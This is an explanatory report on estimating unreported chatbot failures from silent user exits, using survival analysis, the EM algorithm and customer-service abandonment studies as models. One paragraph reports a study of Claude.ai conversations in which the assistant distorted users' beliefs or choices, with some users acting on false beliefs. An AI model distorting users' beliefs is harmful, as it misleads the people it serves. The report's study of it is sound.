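# Estimating Unreported Chatbot Failures from Users Who Leave Without Complaint

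## What a chat log records and what it leaves out

The company that runs a chat assistant keeps logs of its conversations and would like to use them to estimate how often the assistant fails. The logs are a poor guide because few users rate an answer or object to it, and someone who got nothing useful may just close the window. Two long-established statistical methods deal with incomplete data like this. Survival analysis handles events whose timing is only partly known, and the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm fits a model when some of the data are missing. Whether these methods can estimate the true failure rate from users who leave without complaint depends on why people leave and why people complain, and a log seldom contains either reason.

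### Why a count of complaints is not a failure rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 6,300 conversations that 372 Google developers had with the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The developers could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under every answer, but they did so on only 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. An automated analysis of their follow-up messages found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. But a third of the conversations consisted of a single request, so they had no follow-up to analyze. The sample also included only people who had made more than ten requests during the period, so it left out any developer who gave up after three unsuccessful questions.

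Silence alone does not show that a chat failed, because satisfied users mostly keep quiet too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in two public collections of real chats, LMSYS and WildChat, later user messages often contain negative feedback, while positive feedback is rare.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a log contains 100,000 conversations, and we look at what the user does after one of the assistant's answers in each. In 2,000 conversations the user complains, meaning they give any explicit sign of failure, such as a thumbs-down or a correction in the next message. In 38,000 the user makes a silent exit, ending the conversation without a complaint, rating or closing message. In the remaining 60,000 the user continues without complaint. For simplicity, the example assumes that every complaint marks a real failure.

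A provider that counts complaints would put the failure rate at 2%, which is only a lower bound. The true rate depends on the reporting rate, the probability that a user complains after a failure, which the log doesn't record. If users report half of all failures, the 2,000 complaints represent 4,000 failures and the true rate is 4%. If they report one in ten, the true rate is 20%, and the log is consistent with either figure. The silent exits would add nothing to the failure rate if none followed a failure, but would bring it to at least 40% if all did. Complaint counts can also mislead when comparing two versions of an assistant, since a version whose mistakes are harder to spot can draw fewer complaints while making more mistakes.

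### Wrong answers, noticed failures and dissatisfaction

So far, this report has used "failure" to mean several things that a provider might want to estimate. Suppose three people ask an assistant for a tax deadline. Anna gets last year's date, thanks the assistant and leaves satisfied. Ben gets the same wrong date but sees the mistake when he checks the tax office's website. Carla gets the right date, finds that it passed yesterday and leaves annoyed.

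From here on, a failure is an answer that did not meet the user's need, whether it was false or just useless, and whether or not the user noticed. A count of failures would include Anna and Ben, while a count of noticed failures would include only Ben. A count of dissatisfied users would include Carla, whose answer was fine, and probably Ben. The distinction matters to anyone who works from user behaviour. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their sentiment scores measure perception and not correctness, because a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with one that is plausible but subtly wrong.

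A failure can directly cause a complaint or a frustrated exit only if the user notices it. Anna's conversation looks exactly like a success, so modelling exits cannot identify it as a failure. A method based only on complaints and departures can therefore estimate, at most, the rate of noticed failures. Finding out how many failures users don't notice requires checking the answers themselves.

Even users who notice a failure may leave no sign of it in the log. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's assistant, for cases where the assistant had distorted a user's beliefs or choices. This differs from failure as defined here, but the same obstacle arose. The method could detect realised harm only when the user showed some recognition of it in the same conversation, and the paper notes that users might feel regret without telling the assistant. Some users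 did express regret after sending messages the assistant had drafted for them. Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief.

### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier curve

In longer conversations, the log may not show when the first failure happened. If a conversation ends before any failure has appeared, the observer knows only that the first failure, if there was going to be one, would have come after the last turn. Statisticians call this partial knowledge censoring. It is right-censoring when the event is known only to fall after an observed time, as it is here, and left-censoring when the event is known only to fall before one. For example, a user who writes at turn six that the code "has been broken for a while" indicates that the failure came earlier, but not at which turn.

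The standard treatment of right-censored data goes back to 1958, when Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, set out what they called the product-limit estimate. The idea is to break survival into steps. To get past turn four without a failure, a conversation must get past turn one, then turn two, and so on, and the conversations still running at each turn supply an estimate for that step. Let n(u) be the number of conversations that reach turn u without an earlier failure, and d(u) the number that fail there. The estimated chance of getting past turn t without a failure is then

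S(t) = the product of (1 − d(u)/n(u)) over all turns u up to t.

A conversation that stops early counts in n(u) until it ends and then drops out of the calculation, so the estimate doesn't require guessing how it would have continued. The Kaplan–Meier curve plots this estimate against t and steps down at each failure.

Five made-up conversations show the arithmetic, assuming for now that any failure is visible. Conversation A fails at turn 2. B stops after turn 3 with no failure. C fails at turn 4. D stops after turn 5 with no failure. E has no failure through turn 8, when observation ends.

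| Turn | Conversations at risk | Failures | Factor | Estimated chance of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 (C, D, E) | 1 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 1 (E) | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

So an estimated 47% of conversations fail by turn 8. Counting B and D as successes would lower the estimate to 40% (two failures in five), and discarding them would raise it to 67% (two in three). The relative error can be much larger with more data. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, 1,100 items are tested and 250 of them leave observation after a year. Discarding those 250 puts estimated two-year survival below 2%, while the product-limit estimate is nearly 13%.

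All this rests on independent censoring, the assumption that when observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have occurred. Kaplan and Meier assumed it for most of their paper and warned that in practice it "deserves careful scrutiny". *Survival Analysis Part I*, a 2003 tutorial, explains that people lost to follow-up at some point should be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* adds that this need hold only among people with the same measured characteristics. It also notes that the common label "non-informative censoring" has a slightly different technical meaning. In the table, independent censoring means that B, had it continued, would have faced the same risk at turn 4 as C, D and E did.

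### Runs that stop on schedule and users who stop for a reason

Several recent tests of language models satisfy that assumption by design. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, put eight models through 84,540 runs of a task adapted from the marshmallow test, the psychology experiment on whether children can wait for a bigger treat. At each of up to 20 steps, the model either waits for a larger reward or takes a smaller one, which ends the run. The models took the smaller reward in 14,025 runs, about one in six. Nearly all the others reached step 20 and count as right-censored there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, followed nine models over 36,951 turns in which scripted follow-up messages were designed to talk the model out of a correct answer. The event was the first answer inconsistent with the correct one,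 and conversations without such an answer were censored after eight rounds. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) has the same design with a limit of ten turns, and its event is the first answer whose safety score falls below a threshold.

The experimenters set the limit in advance, so it does not depend on how well a particular run is going, and the censoring does not bias the estimate. These studies also have an outcome for every turn, either because the task defines it or because a grader scores each answer. Since every censored run stops at the same step, the Kaplan–Meier curve up to that step is simply the share of runs still going. Kaplan and Meier noted that their estimate reduces to this share when no losses occur earlier. The studies show that time-to-failure is useful for describing a model. They give little support for applying the method to users who leave, because none of them had to estimate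 what would have happened in a run that stopped before it failed or reached the limit.

*One Battle After Another* (2025) is closer to real use. It simulates a user with limited patience in dialogues that can last 50 turns, and plots the share of dialogues still active at each turn. With the best models, half the dialogues have ended by around turn 15, and with the others, by around turn 10. The end of a dialogue can serve as a measure of failure here because the rules of the simulation connect the two, but real users also leave because they have what they came for or are interrupted.

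If B, in the five conversations above, left after turn 3 because the third answer was useless, that exit is a failure at turn 3, with four conversations at risk. The chance of reaching turn 8 without a failure then drops to 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.40. If D also left at turn 5 because of a useless answer, it drops to 0.20. If both left satisfied, and nothing would have gone wrong later, it is 0.60. The estimated share of failing conversations therefore ranges from 40% to 80% depending on why two users left, and the log is identical in every case.

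This is informative censoring, meaning that the timing of censoring depends on the event time under study, even after the analyst accounts for the measured characteristics of the user and conversation (the covariates). *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in studies of how long patients stay on a drug. Patients whose skin does not improve are more likely to move to another hospital and be recorded as "lost to follow-up". They are also more likely than most to give up the drug, so the data from the remaining patients make it look better than it is. One remedy is to give extra weight to patients who stay but resemble those who left, though Barenbrug and colleagues caution that this cannot fully correct for causes of leaving that nobody measured. A chat provider can measure the topic, hour and length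 of a conversation, but it has not measured the quality of the last answer as the user saw it. Kaplan and Meier had already noted that times and labels alone cannot show that censoring depends on the event time.

### Labels that go missing because of what they would show

Each of the 100,000 conversations in the example has a single answer, so the description can leave out timing. Every conversation has a label, failure or no failure, and most of the labels are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. For methods based on the likelihood (the probability that a model gives to the observed data, as a function of the model's parameters), the data must be missing at random, and the parameters that govern the missingness must be distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate.

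Data are "missing at random" when, given everything observed, the probability that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. The name is misleading, because the definition does not require pure chance. Suppose a provider has staff check one coding conversation in fifty and one cooking conversation in five hundred, picked at random within each topic. The missing labels are missing at random, since the log records the topic. Data are "missing not at random" when the probability still depends on the missing value after accounting for everything observed.

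Complaints are a severe case of the latter. If every complaint marks a real failure, a label appears only when the answer failed. An analyst who treated the other 98,000 labels as missing at random would expect those conversations to resemble the labelled ones and conclude that the assistant fails every time. Counting each missing label as a success would instead give a failure rate of 2%. Neither number is a useful estimate, and a better one requires some account of how failures lead to complaints and exits.

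### The EM algorithm

If such an account exists, we still have to fit it to data in which the most important variable is hidden. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) gave the general form of a procedure that others had discovered many times in special cases. The procedure alternates two steps to search for the parameter values that maximize the likelihood. We write y for the observed data, x for the complete data, which nobody sees in full, and θ for the current guess at the parameters.

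The E-step (expectation) computes, for every candidate value θ′, the average log-likelihood of the complete data, where the average runs over what the missing part might be given y and θ:

Q(θ′ | θ) = E[ log f(x | θ′) | y, θ ].

The M-step (maximisation) takes as its new guess the θ′ that makes Q largest. Then the cycle starts again.

"Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm" opens with an example in which 197 animals fall into four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model gives these categories the probabilities 1/2 + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4, where π is unknown. The method treats the 125 animals as a mixture of two hidden groups, one with probability 1/2 and the other with probability π/4. With a starting value of π = 0.5, the E-step puts 125 × 0.125/0.625 = 25 animals in the second hidden group. The M-step treats that 25 as a real count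 and re-estimates π as (25 + 34)/(25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 0.608. The next cycle gives 0.624, and after a few more the estimate settles at 0.627. The 38,000 silent exits are likewise one count that merges two groups, those that followed a failure and those that did not. Which group an exit belongs to is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes.

Dempster and colleagues proved that a cycle never lowers the likelihood. The log-likelihood of the observed data splits into a difference,

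L(θ′) = Q(θ′ | θ) − H(θ′ | θ),

where H is the average log-probability of the complete data given the observed data. The M-step chooses θ′ to maximise Q, so Q cannot fall. H is at its largest when θ′ equals the old guess θ (this follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions), so a move to any other value leaves H the same or lowers it. Since H enters with a minus sign, L cannot fall either.

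The EM algorithm never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, but it can still stop at a peak that isn't the highest. If the likelihood has several peaks, the starting guess may determine which one EM reaches. Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, showed that under fairly general conditions EM converges to stationary points, where the likelihood is locally flat. Wu also showed that EM converges to the unique maximum when the likelihood has only one peak and meets a smoothness condition.

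For chat logs the greater danger is a ridge, a line of equally high points on the likelihood, because EM stops at one of them. A ridge can occur when a quantity is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Dempster and colleagues remark that parameters can be identifiable from the complete data but not from the incomplete data. This happens when EM estimates both the failure rate and the reporting rate from only the 2,000 complaints among 100,000 conversations. If the starting guess is 10% failures and 50% reporting, the E-step finds about 5,160 hidden failures among the 98,000 conversations without a complaint. The M-step then gives a failure rate of 7.2% and a reporting rate of 28%, and further cycles change nothing. If the starting guess is 40% and 10%, EM stops after one cycle at 38.8% and 5.2%. Both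 answers fit the data perfectly, and the computer gives no error message, because the complaints determine only the product of the two rates, which is 2% in each case. In the animal example, the other three counts determined π and therefore how to split the 125. A chat log needs further information to determine how many of the exits without complaint were failures.

There are four competing views on where that something should come from. The most ambitious is to model how users behave after good and bad answers, then use EM to divide the 38,000 exits between the two. A sceptical view is that no model can determine the failure rate from logs alone, so an analyst without outside information can report only a range. A third is to estimate what share of failures users report and scale up the 2,000 complaints to match. The fourth is to have a human reader or a language model judge from the transcripts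 which answers failed, so that the estimate no longer depends on whether users complained.

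## How silent abandonment was estimated in customer-service chats

The closest published precedent for splitting silent exits into two groups is *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025), which studied customers who open a chat with a company, wait for a human agent and give up without closing the window. The chats analysed in detail involved no bots, and the study modelled when customers lost patience, not whether they got a bad answer. A customer who waits, reads a useless reply and leaves without a word counts as served, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often an AI assistant fails. But Castellanos and colleagues had much the same gap in their records as a chat provider. They filled it using survival analysis and the EM algorithm, and had hand-labelled conversations to check the result against.

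### Customers who leave the window open

When a caller gives up on a phone queue and hangs up, the phone system records the time. A customer in a chat queue can switch to another tab or walk away, and the chat stays in the queue until an agent opens it and writes to someone who is no longer there. At the company that Castellanos and colleagues studied most closely, agents had to write to an unresponsive customer at least twice more, with at least ten minutes between attempts. The software closed a chat after two hours without customer activity.

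Silent abandonment is easy to spot if customers cannot write until an agent arrives, because a customer who left early never writes anything. But many companies let customers describe their problem while they wait. Someone who wrote in the queue and sent nothing afterwards may have left before the agent arrived, or may have stayed and read the agent's answer. The timestamps look the same in both cases, so these conversations are uncertain.

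Across 17 Western companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations were uncertain in this sense, with an average of 22%. Known abandonments, where the customer closed the window while waiting, made up only 0.1% to 10.1%. An earlier version of the study, *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), included companies that don't let customers write while they are in the queue, so no guesswork is necessary. It found that 3% to 59% of conversations at those companies were silent abandonments. On average, about two-thirds of the customers who gave up did so silently, though at one transport company only 27% did. Silent abandonment is clearly common, but its rate varies too much between companies for one to use another's figure.

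The detailed data covered 332,978 conversations from May 2017 at a US telecommunications company that let customers write messages while they waited in the queue. Customers were known to have abandoned 5.1% of these conversations and clearly received service in 70.5%. The remaining 24.4% were uncertain, so without further information, the true abandonment rate could be anywhere from 5.1% to 29.5%.

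### Reading transcripts to narrow the range

To narrow that range, Castellanos and colleagues read a random sample of 650 uncertain conversations in full. They judged that the customer had been served in 342 and had silently abandoned the queue in 308. They then trained a model on these labels to classify the rest. Its inputs included how often certain words appeared, how long the customer had waited, how much the agent wrote and how long the chat stayed open.

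The best model was a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it would score a randomly chosen abandoned conversation higher than a randomly chosen served one 85% of the time. At the chosen cut-off, the model correctly identified 85% of the abandoned conversations and 76% of the served ones. It correctly classified 91% of a further 100 conversations held back for a final check. Much of its accuracy depended on what happened after an agent joined. The best AUC was 0.69 when the researchers used only information available while the customer was still waiting.

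The classifier labelled 51.8% of the uncertain conversations as abandoned, which made up 12.6% of all conversations. Adding the known cases brings total abandonment to 17.7%, more than three times the 5.1% the company had been counting. Including the newly labelled cases also raises the average wait among customers who gave up from 7.3 to 15.9 minutes. Agents were spending an estimated 15.3% of their capacity on chats with people who had left.

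The 17.7% estimate may be slightly too high. Of the uncertain conversations labeled by hand, 47.4% were marked as abandoned, and using that share instead would give a total of 16.7%. The classifier also mistakes served conversations for abandoned ones more often than the reverse. Correcting its 51.8% for the published error rates lowers it to about 46% and the total to 16.2%. Castellanos and colleagues do not make these adjustments, but all three totals are close and far above 5.1%.

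### Two older ways to estimate patience

To decide how many agents to employ, a company needs to know how long customers are willing to wait, and a count of abandonments does not show this. Estimating patience is a problem in survival analysis. Each customer has a patience time, after which they give up, and a required wait, which is how long the company would take to reach them if they stayed, but the records never show both.

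Mandelbaum and Zeltyn's 2013 method for call centres deals with callers who either get an answer or hang up. For a caller who gets an answer, patience is right-censored, because we know only that it was longer than the wait. If patience follows an exponential distribution, a waiting customer is equally likely to give up in any minute, however long they have already waited. The estimated rate of giving up is then

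θ = known abandonments / total time that customers spent waiting.

If 100 callers wait a total of 1,000 minutes and 20 hang up, there is one abandonment per 50 minutes of waiting, so the estimated mean patience is 50 minutes.

Hospital emergency departments have a further difficulty, because patients may leave without telling anyone. When staff call the patient's name and get no answer, they know that the patient's patience ran out at some point before the call. That makes it left-censored. Yefenof and colleagues adapted the call-centre approach to such data in 2022. Their estimate of θ is the difference between two rates:

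θ = (customers served / time those customers waited) − (all customers except known abandonments / total observed time).

The first rate estimates θ + γ, where γ is the rate at which the company reaches waiting customers. Customers are served only if an agent reaches them before their patience runs out, so a served customer's wait depends on both θ and γ. The second rate estimates γ alone, so subtracting it from the first gives an estimate of θ.

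The emergency-department method assumes that staff know which patients left, and hospital records usually show this. In a chat queue where customers can write while they wait, about a quarter of the labels for who left could be missing, as they were at the telecommunications company. Castellanos and colleagues used the EM algorithm to fill in the missing labels.

### The EM algorithm for chat queues

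The model has three parameters: θ, γ and q. A customer's patience is exponentially distributed with rate θ, so its mean is 1/θ. The required wait is exponentially distributed with rate γ. A customer who gives up closes the window with probability q and otherwise leaves silently. In a chatbot log, losing patience corresponds to noticing a failure, closing the window corresponds to complaining, and q corresponds to the reporting rate.

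Let U be the recorded time. For a known abandonment, U is when the customer closed the window, and otherwise it is when an agent became available. If all outcomes were known, each conversation would contribute one of three terms to the likelihood.

| Outcome | What U shows about patience | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Served | Longer than U | exp(−θU) × γ exp(−γU) |
| Known abandonment | Exactly U | q × θ exp(−θU) × exp(−γU) |
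| Silent abandonment | Shorter than U | (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−θU)) × γ exp(−γU) |

The term for a served customer is the probability that patience lasted past U times the density of a required wait of exactly U. The term for a known abandonment is the density of patience running out at exactly U, times the probability that the required wait was longer than U, times the probability q that a customer who leaves signals it. The last term uses the probability that patience ran out before U and the probability 1 − q of leaving without a signal.

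An uncertain conversation could belong in the first row or the last. The E-step gives it a weight w, the estimated probability that the customer had already left:

w = 1 − exp(−θU).

This weight is the probability that an exponential patience time is shorter than U. With a mean patience of 81 minutes, it is about 0.06 after a 5-minute wait, 0.22 after 20 minutes and 0.52 after an hour. Three uncertain conversations with those waits together count as 0.80 silent abandonments and 2.20 served customers.

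The M-step treats these fractions as real counts. If n is the number of conversations, K the number of known abandonments and A the sum of the weights, the updates for q and γ are

q = K / (K + A)

γ = (n − K) / total observed time.

No such formula exists for θ, so the computer searches for the value that satisfies

K/θ + Σ wU exp(−θU)/(1 − exp(−θU)) = Σ (1 − w)U,

where the sums run over all conversations and w is zero for those that are not uncertain. Abandonments, known or estimated, push θ up through the left side of the equation. Time that customers spent waiting without giving up pushes it down through the right.

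The new θ produces new weights, and the cycle repeats until the three parameters together change by less than a millionth. Castellanos and colleagues ran the algorithm from four starting points, with the uncertain conversations all set as abandoned, all set as served, at even odds, and at the classifier's probabilities. It reached the same answer each time. The waiting times provide extra information, so the flat ridge that made EM useless for complaints alone is not a problem here. But agreement between starting points shows only that the model has one best fit to these data, and the model can still be wrong.

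### How well the patience estimate held up

Nobody knows the true patience of these customers, so Castellanos and colleagues made a reference estimate by applying the emergency-department method to a sample of 2,500 conversations, including the 650 they had labelled by hand. They then compared it with the estimates that EM and simpler approaches produced from the full data.

| Method | Estimated mean patience (minutes) |
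|---|---|
| Emergency-department method, hand-labelled sample | 81.90 |
| EM | 81.11 |
| Emergency-department method, labels from the classifier | 69.32 |
| Emergency-department method, all uncertain customers served | 188.07 |
| Call-centre method, all uncertain customers served | 166.42 |
| Call-centre method, all uncertain customers abandoned | 28.27 |
| Emergency-department method, all uncertain customers abandoned | 13.17 |

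The methods that ignore the uncertainty give patience estimates ranging from 13 to 188 minutes. The EM estimate, which did not use the hand labels, is within a minute of the reference. The company sent an automatic message encouraging customers to get on with their day while they waited, and many were returning customers who knew what to expect. This may explain why estimated patience was more than an hour when the average wait was about eight minutes.

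The published comparison has no margin of error, but a rough calculation from the fitted rates puts the standard error of the 81.90 minutes at about 8 minutes, assuming a simple random sample. Actual waits varied more than the model allows, so the real error is probably larger. The gap of less than one minute between EM's estimate and the reference is therefore partly luck, and the classifier's 69 minutes is not clearly worse than EM's 81. The reference also shares most of EM's assumptions about patience and waiting, so the comparison can test how EM handles the missing labels but not whether patience is exponential.

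Castellanos and colleagues list six assumptions:

1. Patience has an exponential distribution.
2. The required wait has an exponential distribution.
3. A customer who gives up signals it with a fixed probability q.
4. Patience and the required wait are independent.
5. Whether a customer would signal is independent of the required wait.
6. All customers have the same θ and q.

Earlier research on call centres supports the first two assumptions. The fourth is plausible here because the company determines how long customers wait and tells them nothing about it. An AI assistant's answers, by contrast, can affect both when a user gives up and when the conversation would otherwise have ended. Castellanos and colleagues write of the fifth that "we do not have evidence to support this assumption". They adopted it to keep the mathematics manageable and suggest that later work relax it.

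Their own results contradict the sixth, that customers are all alike. In an extended version of the model, patience can vary with the customer's characteristics. Customers who typed at least two words while waiting had 2.86 times the patience of those who typed one or none. Returning customers had 2.44 times the patience of new ones, and customers who wrote something negative had about 0.62 times the patience of neutral ones. These correlations are enough to show that customers differ, but Castellanos and colleagues recommend an experiment to test whether letting people write makes them more patient.

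### Whether the model gives the right number of abandonments

A chat provider wants to know how many silent exits followed a failure, and estimates patience only to get that number. The corresponding test is whether the fitted model gives the right number of abandonments. The paper does not report this test, but its published figures are enough to run it.

When two exponential clocks run side by side, the probability that the patience clock runs out first is θ/(θ + γ). Mean patience is 81.11 minutes and the mean required wait is 8.77 minutes, so the model implies that

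8.77 / (8.77 + 81.11) = 9.8%

of customers give up. The classifier's figure is 17.7%. The fitted q leads to a similar conclusion by another route. EM estimated that 58% of customers who give up close the window. If those customers are 5.1% of the total, then 5.1/0.58 = 8.8% give up altogether. That leaves 3.7% for silent abandonment, or about 15% of the uncertain conversations. Castellanos and colleagues put 47% of them in that group when they read the transcripts.

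EM's estimate of patience matched the reference, but EM identified less than a third of the silent abandonments that the labels imply. The reference estimate also implies too few abandonments. Its mean patience of 81.90 minutes implies that 9.7% of customers give up, while the hand labels used to calculate it put the share near 17%. Missing labels cannot explain this second gap, because no labels were missing from the reference sample. At least one of the assumptions that the two methods share must be wrong.

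Differences between customers are one possible cause, since two companies can have the same average patience but very different abandonment rates. Suppose half the customers have a mean patience of 20 minutes and the other half 142 minutes. The overall mean is still 81 minutes, but with a mean required wait of 8.77 minutes, 30% of the first half and 6% of the second would give up, or 18% of all customers.

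The paper therefore supports using EM to estimate average patience in this one company, within a fairly wide margin, but not to count the people who left. Castellanos and colleagues recommend the classifier for the count and EM for patience.

### A seventh assumption

Part of the shortfall comes from the E-step. A conversation is uncertain when the customer fell silent, which can happen whether the customer was served or left. The weight should therefore depend on how common silence is in each group, but the published formula omits this. The derivation below is not in the paper.

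Let s be the probability that a served customer sends nothing after the agent arrives. For a customer whose required wait was U, the probability of having left silently is (1 − q)(1 − exp(−θU)), and the probability of having been served and then staying silent is s exp(−θU). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent customer had left is the first of these divided by their sum:

w = (1 − q)(1 − exp(−θU)) / [(1 − q)(1 − exp(−θU)) + s exp(−θU)].

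If s = 1 − q, that factor cancels and the denominator becomes 1, which leaves the published weight of 1 − exp(−θU). The published weight is correct only if this equality holds, meaning that served customers fall silent exactly as often as departing customers leave the window open. There is no obvious reason for the two rates to match, since replying to an agent and closing a window are different acts.

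The proof in the paper's appendix confirms this reading. It treats every uncertain customer, including those who were served, as someone who would not signal when abandoning. It also relies on this tendency not to signal being independent of whether the customer abandoned. Neither condition is among the paper's six listed assumptions.

The simulations also assume that s, the share of served customers who fall silent, equals 1 − q. Castellanos and colleagues set θ = 4 and γ = 10 per hour and q = 0.5 in one simulation, and EM recovered all three values almost exactly. Their estimates that treat every uncertain customer as having abandoned include θ = 7.51 and γ = 4.15. The call-centre formulas give nearly the same values, 7.50 and 4.17, if half the served customers fall silent (s = 1 − q), but 5.00 and 6.67 if only a fifth do. The simulated settings with q = 0.9 and q = 0.1 show the same pattern.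 The simulations therefore confirm that the algorithm works when s = 1 − q, but they don't test other values of s.

In the real data, the condition fails. If s equalled 1 − q, the share of all customers who fell silent would also be 1 − q, which is 42% at the fitted value of q. The actual share was 24.4%. The classifier's results suggest that about 71% of customers who gave up did so silently, while only about 14% of served customers sent nothing after the agent arrived. Silence was then about five times as likely after abandonment as after service, and the weights change considerably:

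| Wait (minutes) | Published weight | Weight if silence is five times as likely after abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

These figures hold mean patience at 81 minutes. A full refit would change that too.

Adding s to the model as a fourth parameter would not be enough to fix it. If s were the same after every wait, the customers who replied to the agent would be a representative sample of everyone served, and their waits would average 1/(θ + γ). Their waits averaged 5.3 minutes, which with the fitted γ implies a mean patience of about 13 minutes, nearly the same as the estimate in the last row of the table of methods. About 40% of customers would then have given up, which is impossible because known abandonments and uncertain conversations together make up only 29.5%.

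The most likely explanation is that long waits make customers less likely to reply even when they are served. Customers in uncertain conversations had waited 17.3 minutes on average, more than three times as long as those who replied. After waiting half an hour, a customer may not see the agent's answer until much later and have no reason to write back. A better model would let s rise with the wait, and the hand-labelled conversations could be used to estimate by how much. The equivalent quantity for a chat assistant is the share of satisfied users who leave without saying anything, which a log of exits does not contain.

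### Deciding when a chat is over

*What You Say Versus When You Say It*, a January 2026 follow-up by Castellanos, Daw and Yom-Tov, examines the related question of whether a quiet chat has finished. It uses 70,662 chats between customers of a US food-delivery company and human agents, who could use AI-generated reply suggestions. The company closed many chats automatically, which could cut off a slow customer before the problem was solved.

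Few chats had a clear ending. In 5,145, the customer signalled that the matter was settled, for example by thanking the agent. In another 96, Castellanos and colleagues established that the customer had come back within an hour to complain of being cut off. They had to match these chats by hand because the data had no customer identifiers. The other 65,421 chats, about 93%, had neither sign. The researchers estimated that 19% of chats had closed too early, using a method for data in which only some of the positive cases are labelled.

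The researchers then compared models that use the timing of messages with models that read the text. The main timing model was a Hawkes process, in which each new message makes another more likely and the effect fades with time. It predicted whether another message would arrive within 60 seconds about as well as any other model, but it was much worse at determining whether the service was over. Its estimated chance of another message jumps after every message, including the last, and then falls as the silence continues, whether the customer is satisfied or has just been cut off.

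DistilBERT, a small language model trained on labelled chats, was better at recognising the end of a chat. Its AUC was roughly 0.82 to 0.90 when the researchers applied it after each message in the chats with a clear ending. Llama 3 and Phi-3, which received only instructions and at most a few examples, did poorly on long conversations. Both date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

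The advantage of text over timing is encouraging for estimating silent exits, because a provider has the text of every conversation. But the result comes from customers who made their situation clear, either by thanking the agent or by coming back to complain. Castellanos and colleagues had no verified outcomes for the 65,421 chats without such a sign, which most resemble silent exits.

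## The case for estimating hidden failures from exits

A customer in a chat queue decides when to give up, but the company determines how long the wait is. With an AI assistant, the user decides both when to give up and when the need is met. A user who is making little or no progress may accept a partial answer and leave neither satisfied nor quite frustrated.

There is still a good argument for modelling exits. The example log of 100,000 conversations contains 19 silent exits for every complaint. Every user leaves, including those who never click a thumbs-down or answer a survey, and the provider already has the records. If people leave more often after a bad answer than after a good one, those records contain information about failures. Ignoring exits also requires an assumption, because a failure rate of 2% is correct only if every user who kept quiet got a good answer. Modelling them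 at least makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them.

Nobody appears to have published such a model for an AI assistant. The estimator below is a constructed example with invented numbers, but it borrows methods long used in medicine and engineering.

### A model of one answer

Suppose an answer fails with probability p. After a failure, the user complains with probability r, leaves silently with probability a, and otherwise continues without complaint. After a good answer, the user leaves silently with probability b and otherwise continues.

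| What the log shows | Count | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 2,000 | pr |
| Silent exit | 38,000 | pa + (1 − p)b |
| User continues without complaint | 60,000 | p(1 − r − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b) |

The likelihood multiplies the three probabilities, each raised to the power of its count:

L = (pr)^2,000 × [pa + (1 − p)b]^38,000 × [p(1 − r − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]^60,000.

The counts must add up to 100,000, so the log gives only two independent numbers, but the model has four unknowns. Suppose a pilot study found that r = 0.20 and a = 0.60, so after a failure one user in five complains and three in five leave silently. EM then has to estimate only p and b.

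The E-step computes the probability that a silent exit followed a failure, and the same probability for a user who continued:

w(exit) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

w(continue) = p(1 − r − a) / [p(1 − r − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

The second weight is easy to forget. A user who gets a useless answer may rephrase the question without objecting, and the log then shows an ordinary follow-up. The M-step adds up the expected failures, F, and re-estimates both parameters:

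F = 2,000 + 38,000 × w(exit) + 60,000 × w(continue)

p = F / 100,000

b = 38,000 × [1 − w(exit)] / (100,000 − F).

With starting values of p = 0.30 and b = 0.25, w(exit) is 0.18/0.355 = 0.507 and w(continue) is 0.06/0.585 = 0.103. The E-step estimates about 19,270 failures among the silent exits and 6,150 among the users who continued. Adding the 2,000 complaints gives about 27,420 failures, so p falls to 0.274 and b rises to 0.258. Further cycles continue to lower p and raise b.

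| Cycle | p | b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.258 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.304 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.335 |
| 20 | 0.107 | 0.352 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.356 |

EM converges to an estimate of 10,000 failures, of which 2,000 led to complaints, 6,000 to silent exits and 2,000 to another message without a complaint. Convergence is slow because so many labels are missing. Craiu and Duchesne (2004) point out in *Inference based on the EM algorithm for the competing risks model* that the speed of EM depends directly on how much information is missing. Here 98% of the labels are missing, and near the limit each cycle removes only about 17% of the remaining error. The computing time is trivial, but stopping too early could produce a badly wrong estimate. An analyst who stopped once p changed by less than 0.01 would finish after nine cycles and report a failure rate of 15%.

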